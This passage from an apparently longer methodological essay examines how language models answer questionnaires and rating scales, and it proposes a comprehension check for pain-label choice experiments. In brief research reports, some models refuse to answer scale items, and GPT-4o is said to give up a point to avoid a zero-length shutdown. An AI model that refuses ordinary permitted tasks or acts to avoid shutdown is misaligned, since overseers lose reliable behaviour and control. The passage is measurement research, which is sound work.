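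Researchers can also reverse the statement and leave the scale alone, for example by changing "I stay calm under pressure" to "I panic under pressure". The respondent should now pick the opposite words, so the number again changes from 2 to 6. Many questionnaires include reverse-worded items, and researchers flip those answers before adding up the score.

Other ways of answering produce different patterns of answers. In this table, each respondent starts with 2, "somewhat agree", on a scale where 1 means "strongly agree".

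| How the respondent answers | Scale reversed | Item reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the options and the statement | 6, "somewhat agree" | 6, "somewhat disagree" |
| Assumes that low numbers always mean agreement | 2, "somewhat disagree" | 6, "somewhat disagree" |
| Agrees with everything | 6, "somewhat agree" | 2, "somewhat agree" |
| Always picks the digit 2 | 2, "somewhat disagree" | 2, "somewhat agree" |
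| Always picks the second option in the list | 2, "somewhat disagree" | 2, "somewhat agree" |

Only the respondent who assumes that low numbers mean agreement has misread the options. The last three have habits that would distort their answers even if they understood every word. The digit habit and the position habit give the same answer here because the digit 2 is also second in the list. If the list is printed from 7 down to 1, with each number still attached to its words, the digit habit still produces a 2 but the position habit produces a 6.

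### A personality test in 2,500 versions

Reversing the scale was one part of a much larger experiment by Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave models the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements and scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism from 1 to 5. Their main model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, as are the other three. They varied five things:

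- the instructions (five templates)
- the wording of the statements (the original and four paraphrases)
- the language (ten)
- the option labels (Arabic numerals, or letters or Roman numerals in upper or lower case)
- the order of the options (ascending, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, or descending)

Together these give 5 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 2,500 versions. Most changes had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores. Scores with ascending and descending options differed by 0.04 to 0.16 points, depending on the trait. The largest difference, 0.29 points, came from a paraphrase of the statements.

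Averages can hide a few badly wrong answers, though, and 77 versions (3.1%) gave scores far from the rest. Huang and colleagues say that nearly all of these combined Arabic numerals, descending order, and the Arabic or Chinese language, but only 50 of the 2,500 versions have all three features, too few to make up nearly all of the 77. Numerals and descending order could plausibly cause trouble together, because 1 then means strong agreement, which conflicts with the usual idea that a higher number means more. Letters don't create this conflict as strongly. Huang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse at connecting the numbers to their descriptions in Arabic and Chinese.

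Google Translate turned the answer option "a little agree" into a Korean phrase meaning "hardly agree", and the researchers corrected it by hand. Without the correction, even a model with perfect Korean would have seemed to misuse the scale.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the scores were reliable, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores varied less between versions of the test than people's scores vary in a large sample. This standard is lenient because people have different personalities, so their scores should differ, whereas one model should get about the same score on every version. GPT-4 Turbo did not clearly meet even this standard, although Huang and colleagues also call its responses stable. Its standard deviations ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for people.

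Reading the scale backward in a few versions could produce a spread this wide. About 5.6% of GPT-4 Turbo's versions were outliers. If the conscientiousness scores had been mirrored in those versions and identical in all the others, the standard deviation would be about 0.78, close to the actual 0.80. The outliers may not have been mirrored, but the calculation shows that a model can read the scale correctly in most versions and still have very unstable scores.

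### Frequency words in inference prompts

Many language models can't hold a conversation, so researchers can't give them a questionnaire directly. In *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-trained Language Models*, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) instead turned each question into a pair of sentences and trained the models to judge whether the second follows from the first. One pair was "People whom I counted on deceived me" and "It always happened to me". They reasoned that a pessimistic model would be more willing to conclude that the betrayal always happens.

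To build the answer scale, they took frequency words from a published list, sorted them from weakest to strongest, and grouped interchangeable words into levels. People find long lists of options tiring, but a model can score every word separately, so they could use several words per level. These are one model's scores for the pair above, where a higher raw score means that the second sentence seems more likely to follow:

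| Frequency word | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.000 | 0.1226 |
| Very rarely | 0.029 | 0.1226 |
| Rarely | 0.018 | 0.1227 |
| Seldom | 0.020 | 0.1226 |
| Frequently | 0.934 | 0.1254 |
| Often | 0.980 | 0.1235 |
| Very frequently | 0.812 | 0.1299 |
| Always | 0.657 | 0.1309 |

The raw scores peak at "often" and fall at "always". This drop may be correct here, though it would look like a reversal in a choice task. If something always happens, it also often happens, so "always" is the stronger claim and needs more evidence. A model that understands both words should therefore be less likely to infer "always" than "often". Reuben and colleagues mainly attribute the uneven scores to how common each word is in ordinary text.

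They corrected for this by normalising the scores twice, first between terms such as "deceived" and "helped", then between the frequency words. The published numbers match applying a softmax, a formula that turns scores into shares adding up to 1, at both steps. The second softmax starts from numbers that are already similar, so its results are all close to 1/8 (0.125). After the correction, "always" scores highest, but "often" scores below "frequently".

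Reuben and colleagues say they validated the order of the words by looking for clear trends in the scores. This is reasonable for building a scale, but it weakens the scale as a test of comprehension, because if the models' own scores help confirm the order, their later agreement with it is partly guaranteed.

### A wellbeing questionnaire under small changes of format

More recent models can answer a questionnaire directly, but their scores may depend on details unrelated to the questions. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), two of the researchers behind *The Pain Axis*, had tested this earlier in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They adapted the 42-item Ryff scale, a wellbeing questionnaire that covers areas such as autonomy and purpose in life. The options ran from 1 ("strongly agree") through 2 ("somewhat agree") and 3 ("a little agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). They gave the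 model each statement in a separate conversation, so it couldn't look back at its earlier answers to make them consistent.

The researchers kept the questions and answer options the same and made one of five changes to the prompt. In three versions, they told the model to reply inside a code block, end each sentence with a mathematical symbol, or put a flower emoji after every word. In the other two, they told it to dislike cats or had it read a fictional conversation about self-doubt before each statement. The table shows the average total score over about 20 runs and how much each change moved it. A higher total means greater reported wellbeing.

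| Model | Unchanged prompt | Code block | Symbols | Flowers | Dialogue | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 177.7 | +26.4 | +16.5 | +21.4 | +21.1 | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170.3 | +20.3 | +1.9* | +4.7 | +31.9 | +27.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210.0 | +2.6* | −15.6 | no valid data | +43.1 | +25.7 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 160.7 | +4.5* | +12.7 | +22.2 | +6.6 | −6.0 |

The asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant. The largest change, 43.1 points, is equivalent to moving the answer to every statement by about one step on the seven-point scale. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the scores do not track one stable state of wellbeing.

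Tagliabue and Dung also point out that answers within each version were mostly coherent. The scale has 21 reverse-scored items, and they required the scores in at least four of the six areas to have a standard deviation below 2. Nearly all runs passed, whereas random answers would pass only occasionally.

However, the check misses two kinds of error. A model that answered 3 to everything would have scores of 3 and 5 after the reversal, with a standard deviation of about 1, and would pass easily. A model that read the whole scale backwards would also pass, because mirroring every answer leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Its total would be 336 minus the correct total, which would turn Claude Sonnet 3.7's 210 into 126.

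The reversed items also make some totals hard to interpret. If a model gives the same answer k to every statement, its total is

21k + 21(8 − k) = 168

whatever k is. Claude Sonnet 4's unchanged total of 170.3 could therefore come from moderate wellbeing, from neutral answers, or from a habit of giving one answer regardless of the question. Tagliabue and Dung mention that models trained to express uncertainty about themselves may avoid taking a side. An extra task might have made them less cautious, which would explain why Claude Opus 4's score rose under every change, but this is only a guess. Counting how often it answered 4 in each version would be a simple way to test it.

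### Turning replies into scale points

Models don't always reply with a bare number, so Tagliabue and Dung let them add an explanation and used a script to find the score. The script accepted a reply if it contained one number, or the same number several times, and marked it as invalid if it contained no number, two different numbers or a string such as "404". The researchers excluded any run with more than eight invalid replies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 exceeded this limit with the flower emojis because it kept refusing to answer as an AI.

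This rule is easy to reproduce, but it can discard evidence that a model misread an option. If a model wrote "2, because I disagree with this", the script would record moderate agreement. Comparing the number with the explanation would reveal the conflict without new model runs. It would also show whether a model that picks 2 describes its view as "somewhat agree" or "a little agree". Claude Haiku 4.5 merged "slightly" and "somewhat" when it turned them into budget shares, so a model might not distinguish between these options either.

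The dialogue version also instructed the model to rate the dialogue's suitability for a newspaper from 1 to 10. If a script finds only one number in the reply, that number could answer either question. This ambiguity probably doesn't explain the large increase for Claude Sonnet 3.7, since a newspaper rating shouldn't depend on the wellbeing statement. Recording newspaper ratings by mistake would usually pull the total towards 168, not up to 253.

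Researchers can avoid some of these problems by restricting the reply. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses a values questionnaire with six answer options, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and accepts only an exact copy of one of them. This removes the numbers, but also any explanation that might show how the model understood the phrase.

### Position and digits

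*R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a study of psychological testing, uses the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four options each, numbered 0 to 3 by severity. The researchers reversed the options and renumbered them, so that 3 meant the least severe answer, then converted the replies back to the original scale. Reversing the list changed both the position of each option and its digit, which makes an otherwise clear result ambiguous.

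The depression scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell significantly, while those of a Qwen model rose slightly. A model that understood the options and had no bias should have scored about the same as before. The fall is equally consistent with a preference for the last option, which had become the healthiest one, and a preference for high digits. It could also mean that the models sometimes read a higher number as less depression, or as a better result. Renumbering the options without moving them, and then moving them without renumbering, would separate the effect of position from that of the digits.

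Position bias can also depend on the form of the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an audit in which option order had little effect on most models. GPT-5 mini was the exception. Its answers shifted 15.8 percentage points towards the first option when it had to restate its view openly, but 23.3 points towards the last option in a yes-or-no question. Using the bias measured in one format to correct this model's answers in the other would therefore increase the error.

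Individual answers can show position bias even when the overall result is stable, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options from agreement to disagreement changed the main measure only from 0.570 to 0.584, but the underlying responses showed position effects.

For questions with two answers, *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) swaps the letters A and B between prompts, so "favor" is A in one and B in another. If the model keeps choosing A, it is responding to the letter or its position. Longer scales need a further check, because a model might understand that "agree" and "disagree" are opposites but not distinguish the options between them.

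Comparing reply formats can help locate this problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) includes a question about the importance of religion that the model answers with a number in some versions and with the full text of an option in others. If a model's answers are consistent in words but not in numbers, it probably understands the words and has trouble with the numbering. If the model chooses between "Somewhat like me" and "A little like me" according to which comes first, but never confuses either with "Not like me at all", it may treat the first two options as equivalent.

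Some prompts label only the endpoints of a scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a scale from "1 (strongly agree)" to "4 (strongly disagree)", in which 2 and 3 have no description. A model's answers then depend on how it interprets those numbers rather than words such as "somewhat". Comparing this version with a fully labelled one would show whether the words affect the answers.

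### Agreement bias

A model may also agree with whatever statement it reads. This is called agreement bias, or acquiescence, and changing the order of the options won't reliably reveal it, because the model can find "agree" wherever it is. Researchers need a statement and its opposite. If higher numbers mean more agreement, and the answers to the two statements are x and y, then

agreement bias = (x + y − (K + 1)) / 2

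On a seven-point scale, answers of 6 and 2 give a bias of zero, while answers of 6 and 4 give a bias of one point towards agreement.

The formula only works if the statements are real opposites. Someone who neither stays calm nor panics could sensibly disagree with both statements. Huang and colleagues make this objection to a 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues, which tested agreement bias with personality items that were not strict negations of each other. A fairer pair would be "I stay calm under pressure" and "I do not stay calm under pressure", though a model could then fail because it overlooked "not".

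Even a good pair of opposite statements doesn't fully isolate agreement bias, because models can also react to changes in wording that don't change the meaning. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave a political questionnaire to five models, including GPT-5.2. Changing the language from English to Spanish or French reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings between models, and the size of the shifts depended on the wording. Researchers should estimate agreement bias from many pairs and include paraphrases that keep the original direction. If answers vary as much between paraphrases as between opposites, the problem is broader than agreement bias.

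### What a rating of 7 means

A self-rating such as "7 out of 9" has no words for the model to misread, but it is unclear what the number refers to. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with probes of the models' activations in three Llama models, four Gemma models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9.

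They didn't simply record the digit the model wrote. They used the probability p(i) that the model gave to each digit i and calculated the average,

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

If a model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, its rating is the weighted average, 7.4. The average is useful because the most probable digit hardly varied. Its entropy, a measure of variety, was between 0.53 and 1.06 bits, depending on the state, compared with 1 bit for two equally common digits and 3.32 bits for all ten. A written 7 may therefore be little more than the model's usual answer.

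The table compares the ratings with the probe readings. An association of 0.33 means that when the probe reading is one standard deviation higher, the rating is on average 0.33 standard deviations higher. The last column shows how far the rating moved when the researchers steered the model from the low end of a state, such as sad, to the high end, such as happy.

| State | Association with probe before the question | Association with probe after the question | Effect of steering on the rating |
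|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 2.09 points |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.92 points |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.93 points |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.97 points |

The steering results are some evidence that the models understand the direction of the scale, since the rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating changed little compared with how the models wrote. At the same steering strength, a separate model correctly picked the happier of two replies in 148 of 160 pairs, while the wellbeing rating moved by about two points out of nine.

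The ratings also poorly reflected the model's state before the question. As the conversations went on, the wellbeing ratings rose by 0.70 points on average while the probe readings fell. The question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. The ratings matched the probe readings more closely after the question, but this may be partly artificial, because the model is then about to produce the digit and its activations may already contain the rating.

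A rating of happiness also doesn't measure only happiness. Ratings were more closely associated with the probe for their own state than with the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The models' self-ratings were fairly close to their ratings of the user. This might reflect the mood of the whole conversation, or a habit of giving similar numbers to similar questions.

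A wellbeing rating of 7 therefore doesn't establish that a model is happy, or even that it is happier than another model that answers 5, because neither end of the scale is described and the two models may have different usual answers. A drop from 7 to 5 in one model's answers to the same question is more informative, since it is about as large as the average effect of steering from happy to sad. But the drop could also come from another state or from the conversation's general tone.

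The probes are also imperfect, since they may measure the mood a model expresses in its text rather than a separate internal state. Martorell and Bianchi tested only one wording of each question and didn't let the models reason first. Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models' ratings didn't track the state before the question any more closely than smaller models' ratings did, though larger models might still do better.

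## How to check comprehension before reading choices as preferences

Before the main study, survey researchers usually run a pretest, in which a small group tries out the questionnaire, to check that people understand the questions as intended. In one kind of pretest, the cognitive interview, respondents explain aloud what a question means to them and how they arrived at their answer. If several people take "moderate" to mean "hardly any", the researchers can change the word before the main study begins.

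*Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020) tested a quicker way than interviews to find words that people don't understand. Forty people answered questions by drawing an ellipse on a scale, making it wider if they were less certain. One set of questions asked how well each of twelve words described them. Four words were common, such as "talkative", four rare, such as "garrulous", and four invented, such as "brendacious". The ellipses were narrowest for the common words and widest for the invented ones. A single mark on the scale would have hidden this difference, because people may mark the middle either when they don't know a word or when they think it describes them moderately well.

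Wide answers reveal only the confusion that people are aware of. Ellerby and colleagues also asked about increasing a 10% recycling rate "by 50%", which could mean raising it to 15% or to 60%. Respondents seem to have split between the two readings, but there was little sign that individuals noticed the ambiguity. Although their ellipses were about three times as wide as for an unambiguous version, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). A model that confidently takes "excruciating" for a weak word could likewise give a narrow answer in the wrong place, so researchers also need to compare its ordering of the labels with the intended one.

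The six steps below check whether a model understands the pain game's eight labels. Each prompt should start a new conversation, and the researcher should decide what counts as a pass before looking at any choices.

### Step 1: Compare the labels in pairs

The researcher asks the model which of two pains is stronger, for example "very intense pain or excruciating pain", and tells it to reply with one of the phrases. Eight labels make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, or 56 prompts when each pair appears in both orders. A model that always names the first phrase will get 28 of the 56 right, but its two answers for each pair will disagree.

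The simplest score is the share of answers that agree with the intended order. It is a poor pass mark on its own, because a misplaced label affects only a few pairs. These are the scores of models that make one mistake consistently and no others:

| Misreading | Wrong answers out of 56 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Excruciating" falls just below "extremely intense" | 2 | 96% |
| "Excruciating" falls just below "very intense" | 4 | 93% |
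| The three "mild" labels are in reverse order | 6 | 89% |
| "Excruciating" falls just below "moderate" | 8 | 86% |

Ajayi and colleagues checked the order of their seven-step ladders and required at least 95% agreement. The first misreading in the table would pass that check. They also asked for a ranking of all seven steps at once and dropped every ladder that wasn't ranked exactly right, which would catch the misreading.

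For the pain labels, a better rule is to require correct answers in both orders for all seven neighbouring pairs, such as "mild" and "moderate". The researcher should also look for cycles. A cycle occurs if the model says that excruciating pain is stronger than extremely intense pain, extremely intense pain is stronger than very intense pain, and very intense pain is stronger than excruciating pain. No ranking can fit all three answers. If the model gives a consistent answer for all 28 pairs, the number of three-label cycles is

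c = 56 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

where wᵢ is the number of other labels that label i beats. The 56 here is the number of ways to choose three labels from eight, and only coincidentally equals the number of prompts. In the intended order, the labels beat 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, the sum is 56 and there are no cycles. In the example above, the top three labels beat 6 others each, the sum is 55 and there is one cycle. Random answers would produce 14 on average. If a model gets all the neighbouring pairs right and has no cycles, its whole order must be the intended one.

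A model can put a label in the wrong place every time without producing any cycles, so a low cycle count shows only that the model ranks the labels consistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes a similar point about prices, arguing that a model can be perfectly consistent and still assign values that a person would not. It recommends asking people the same questions, which would be especially useful for "excruciating" and "extremely intense" because human comparisons of the two are hard to find. People are inconsistent too, so a fair test compares the model with how often people agree with the intended order, which may be less than 100% of the time.

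### Step 2: Place each label on a number scale

Next, the researcher asks the model to rate each label from 0 (no pain) to 100 (the worst pain imaginable). These prompts show one label at a time, as the game does, rather than a pair. If the model rates "extremely mild" higher than "mild", it has probably overlooked that "extremely" lowers the intensity when it modifies "mild".

Equal numbers can also be a sign that a model doesn't distinguish two labels. Suppose it puts both "intense" and "very intense" at 80. If it can't tell them apart, the researcher should expect the same choice rate for both and treat them as one level. But the model may only be rounding, which the pairwise answers from step 1 can help check. If it consistently ranks "very intense" higher there, it can tell the two apart.

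Forcing a choice between two labels can produce a difference even when the model treats them as equal. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models which of two options they preferred, and also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". These neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of the total, depending on the model. Repeating the 28 comparisons with "about equal" as a third answer would therefore be useful. A model that answers "about equal" even for "mild" and "excruciating" is probably avoiding the question, so the forced answers are still worth collecting.

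A researcher can adapt the ellipse method by asking the model for the lowest and highest number each label could reasonably mean. A range of 10 to 95 for "excruciating" would suggest that the model has little understanding of how strong the word is.

### Step 3: Ask what a human patient would avoid

A model can understand how strong a pain is without tending to avoid it. To separate the two, a researcher can describe two equally effective treatments, one causing a moment of very intense pain and the other a moment of excruciating pain, and ask which a patient would avoid. If the model answers correctly but accepts excruciating pain in a game it plays itself, it probably didn't make that choice because it misunderstood the word.

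In a second version, the patient plays the points game, and the model predicts whether the patient will take the third point at each intensity. This prediction requires weighing pain against points, as the model's own choice does. If the model predicts that the patient will give up the point to avoid excruciating pain, but takes the point when it plays the game itself, it understands both the label and the trade-off.

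A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, because something that distorts a model's choices can also distort its answers about other people, even if the model understands every word. Berg and Kaiser found that steering a model's activations while it processed text about a place changed its own choices and its predictions of the choices of someone who had never visited the place by about the same amount.

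### Step 4: Add controls

The choice task needs several extra prompts:

- **Zero intensity.** Option 3 brings "no pain". A model that still gives up the point is reacting to something other than the amount of pain, as GPT-4o did with a shutdown of zero length.
- **No label.** Option 3 brings "a momentary feeling of pain". This gives a baseline for what the word "pain" does without an intensity label.
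- **A nonsense word.** Option 3 brings "brendacious pain", or preferably pain described by several newly invented words, because models may have seen the published ones in training.
- **A dominated option.** One choice is worse than another in some respect and better in none, so a model pursuing the stated goal has no reason to pick it.

The nonsense word "brendacious" could help explain a reversal like Command R+'s. If a model accepts both "excruciating pain" and "brendacious pain" but avoids "extremely intense pain", it may be treating "excruciating" as a word without a known strength. The researcher could then try "extremely brendacious pain". A model that avoids this but accepts "brendacious pain" is responding to the intensifier, since the adjective means nothing.

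Option 1 is dominated in the original game, but Keeling and colleagues note that choosing it could reflect either a misunderstanding or excessive caution. An extra version could rule out caution as an explanation by making option 1 bring the same pain as option 3 while still earning the fewest points.

### Step 5: Change the wording and the top label

To find out whether the result depends on the wording, the researcher should spread the runs over several versions, such as "a brief sensation of" or "for a moment, you will feel". If the true choice rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of τ, then using w wordings with r runs each gives an average rate with a standard error of

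SE = √(τ²/w + v/(wr))

where v is the average variance of a single choice within a wording. Suppose that the average rate is 50% and τ is 20 percentage points, which makes v equal to 0.21. One wording with 50 runs has a standard error of 21 points. Ten wordings with five runs each have a standard error of 9 points, for the same number of runs.

The researcher should also repeat steps 1 to 3 with "agonising", "unbearable" and "the worst imaginable" each in place of "excruciating". If the model accepts pain labelled "excruciating" but avoids the other three, the problem lies with that word. If it accepts all four, it may respond differently to very strong pain in general.

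### Step 6: Collect the choices and count refusals separately

In the main task, the researcher records how often the model takes the points, avoids the pain, picks the dominated option, refuses or gives an unreadable reply. Counting refusals as avoidance can by itself create a slope, as it did for Claude 3 Opus in the pleasure game.

Excluding refusals is also risky because it can leave no data at some labels. Bianco and Shiller could safely exclude unclear replies because doing so removed at most three from any version of the game. But Claude 3 Opus refused in all 50 runs at "extremely intense" pleasure, so excluding refusals leaves nothing to analyse at that label. It is safest to report refusals at every label and do the analysis twice, once counting refusals as avoidance and once excluding them.

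### Why one slope is not enough

Suppose that a model avoids the pain in 2, 4, 8, 20, 32, 40, 46 and 5 of 50 runs, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Avoidance rises at every step until the last, where it collapses. The Cochran–Armitage trend test, a standard test for a rising or falling rate across ordered groups, numbers the labels from 1 to 8 and calculates

z = Σ(xᵢ − 4.5)kᵢ / √(50 × p̄(1 − p̄) × Σ(xᵢ − 4.5)²)

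where xᵢ is the label's number, kᵢ is the number of runs with avoidance and p̄ is the overall avoidance rate. Here p̄ is 157/400, or 0.3925, so

z = 169.5 / √(50 × 0.3925 × 0.6075 × 42) = 169.5 / 22.4 ≈ 7.6

If the labels made no difference, a value this far from zero would occur in fewer than one in a trillion experiments. The trend is real, but the test does not detect the collapse at the end, because seven labels in order outweigh one reversal.

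A logistic regression has the same weakness. For these counts, it gives a slope of about 0.37, so each step multiplies the odds of avoidance by about 1.45. The table compares its predictions with the data and with an isotonic regression.

| Label | Avoided, out of 50 | Logistic curve | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely mild | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Very mild | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Mild | 8 | 13 | 8 |
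| Moderate | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Intense | 32 | 21 | 30.75 |
| Very intense | 40 | 26 | 30.75 |
| Extremely intense | 46 | 30 | 30.75 |
| Excruciating | 5 | 34 | 30.75 |

The logistic curve predicts the most avoidance at "excruciating", but the model avoided the pain in only 5 runs at that level. A researcher who reported only the slope and its p-value would describe this model as more averse to stronger pain.

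### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the curve that fits the data best among all curves that never fall. It assumes no particular shape, so the curve can rise sharply, slowly or not at all. When each label has the same number of runs, the calculation needs only averages:

1. Go through the counts from left to right until one is lower than the one before it. Here, 46 is followed by 5.
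2. Replace the two with their average, 25.5.
3. If the previous count is higher than the average, include it too. Since 40 is above 25.5, the three counts become (40 + 46 + 5)/3 = 30.33.
4. Repeat until the curve no longer falls. Since 32 is above 30.33, the last four counts become (32 + 40 + 46 + 5)/4 = 30.75. The count before them is 20, so the calculation ends.

The next question is how much worse this curve fits than one that is free to fall. A natural measure is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a set of rates gives to the observed counts. The unrestricted fit uses each label's own rate, pᵢ = kᵢ/50. If mᵢ is the rate from the isotonic fit, twice the gap between the log-likelihoods is

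T = 2 Σ [kᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + (50 − kᵢ) ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − mᵢ))]

The two fits agree on the first four labels, so those labels add nothing to T. For the last four, the log-likelihoods are −87.9 for the unrestricted fit and −133.3 for the isotonic one, so T is about 91.

If the last count had been 45 instead of 5, it would still have been lower than the 46 before it, but the isotonic fit would have replaced both counts with 45.5, and T would have been only 0.12. T therefore distinguishes a small drop from a large one, unlike the rule in *Beyond Mimicry* that often classified a transition as unstable after a single step in the wrong direction.

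### A p-value by simulation

To interpret T, the researcher needs to know how large it becomes by chance when the true rates never fall. A simulation can show this:

1. Treat the isotonic rates as the truth. Here they are 4%, 8%, 16%, 40% and then 61.5% for each of the last four labels.
2. Draw a random count out of 50 for each label from its rate.
3. Fit an isotonic curve to the simulated counts and calculate T.
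4. Repeat this 9,999 times and let r be the number of simulations in which T is at least as large as in the real data.
5. The p-value is (r + 1)/10,000.

A T of 91 is so large that no simulation should reach it, which gives a p-value of 0.0001, the smallest possible with this many repetitions. The researcher can make the test more cautious by giving all eight labels the same rate, since chance produces dips most easily when the true curve is flat. By the usual large-sample formula, T would then average about 5 and exceed 12 in roughly one experiment in twenty.

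The simulation assumes that runs are independent, so the p-value will be far too small if the model runs at temperature 0 and nearly always repeats the same answer. If the test uses several wordings, the researcher should also check whether the reversal appears in most of them, because a huge effect in one wording could account for most of the total.

Ajayi and colleagues used a different simulation. They tested whether the order of the steps helps predict choices left out of the analysis, then shuffled the step labels 200 times to see how well a random order would predict them. Like the trend test, this detects whether the order matters at all, so a curve with a reversal can pass. For GLM-4.5 Base, 99% of the ladders passed, although about nine in ten of its curves fell at least once.

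### What the results allow a researcher to infer

The comprehension check estimates s(L), how strong the model takes a label to be, separately from the choices. The researcher can then combine the two results. In this table, a response counts as reversed only if the fall is larger than sampling error could explain.

| | Monotonic response | Flat response | Reversed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes the check** | The choices follow the stated intensity. This fits a graded preference, but also imitation of people's choices. | The model can rank the labels, but their strength doesn't change its choice. Vary the points to see whether one side simply outweighs the other. | Ignorance of the order is unlikely. The model may not use what it knows, may react to a phrase, or may value the outcome unusually. |
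| **Fails the check** | The model may respond to a cruder cue, such as "mild" against "intense". Do not infer a preference over the finer steps. | The choices say almost nothing about how the model values different intensities. | If the misplaced label is the one at which the choices reverse, misreading is a sufficient explanation. |

A model can pass the comprehension check for some labels and fail it for others. If it misplaces only "excruciating", the researcher can still analyse the other seven labels.

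When the check fails, the researcher can also put the labels in the order the model ranked them and repeat the analysis. Suppose the model in the invented example consistently ranked "excruciating" between "very mild" and "mild" in step 1. In that order, its counts are 2, 4, 5, 8, 20, 32, 40 and 46, which never fall. The choices would then fit a steady aversion to pain combined with one misread word. This reanalysis is convincing only if the new order comes from the comprehension check, because sorting the labels by the choices would make any data look monotonic.

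### Could the check teach the model the scale?

If the model answers the comparisons and then plays the game in the same conversation, it can look back at the list of labels and its own answers. A pass would then no longer show what the model understood when it saw "excruciating" alone. Using separate conversations prevents this if the software doesn't carry memory between them.

Seeing two labels together may help a model understand them, even in a separate conversation, as it did for some of the models Lin and colleagues tested. The single-label questions in step 2 remove this help, so a label needs more testing if it passes in pairs but the model gives it a strange number when it appears alone.

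The researcher can also add a version of the game in which the prompt lists all eight labels from weakest to strongest before stating which one applies. If the reversal disappears, the model probably had not learned the labels' order or failed to use it. If the reversal remains, another explanation is more likely, such as a reaction to the phrase.

### Could a model pass the check but ignore the order in the game?

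This is the more serious objection, because it applies however carefully the researcher separates the conversations. Ajayi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 without reasoning. When shown two steps of the same ladder, it chose the better one 99.0% of the time. But when it compared each step with unrelated statements, only 41.3% of its curves never fell. Both tests asked about preferences, so making the comprehension check resemble the choice task doesn't solve the problem either.

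GPT-5.4's second figure rose to 58.6% with reasoning switched on. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano's rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, although it already chose the better step 95.8% of the time without reasoning. This supports the idea that models can sometimes identify an order without applying it, but many curves still fell somewhere even with reasoning.

A pass therefore rules out only one explanation for a reversal. To bring the check closer to the game, the researcher can also give options 2 and 3 the same number of points and attach a different pain to each, such as very intense and excruciating. A model that uses the labels to avoid pain should choose the option with the weaker pain. If it does so but accepts excruciating pain for an extra point, the problem probably arises when it weighs the pain against the points.

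### Could a monotonic response be an imitation of people?

Language models learn from text in which people avoid severe pain more than mild pain. A model could reproduce that pattern without having any preference of its own. It would still need to read the labels correctly to do so, so a comprehension check can't rule out this kind of imitation.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed that an imitated preference can look orderly. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a safe amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency with equal probability.

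Both models favoured the currency that people liked, but less so when the safe amount was only 5 units and following the preference meant giving up more. The result resembles a graded trade-off, although the preference came from a few sentences in the prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih also report that the models were influenced by choices that reveal no preference, such as people taking 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, since anyone would take the larger amount if the currencies are worth the same.

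A researcher could use a similar manipulation in the pain game by telling the model that most players accept excruciating pain for an extra point, then checking whether its choices shift toward theirs. A large shift would suggest that the model's choices depend on information about what people do. No shift would be weaker evidence against imitation, because a sentence in the prompt may not override what the model learned in training.

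Another approach is to remove the words that a model could imitate. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment with meaningless place names, steering shifted the models' choices even when the visible text was identical. Human attitudes to particular labels can't explain that shift, although the internal patterns came from training on human text. The shift was nearly absent in a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and emerged mainly in a later stage, when developers train a model to favour some replies over others.

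### Do recent studies check comprehension?

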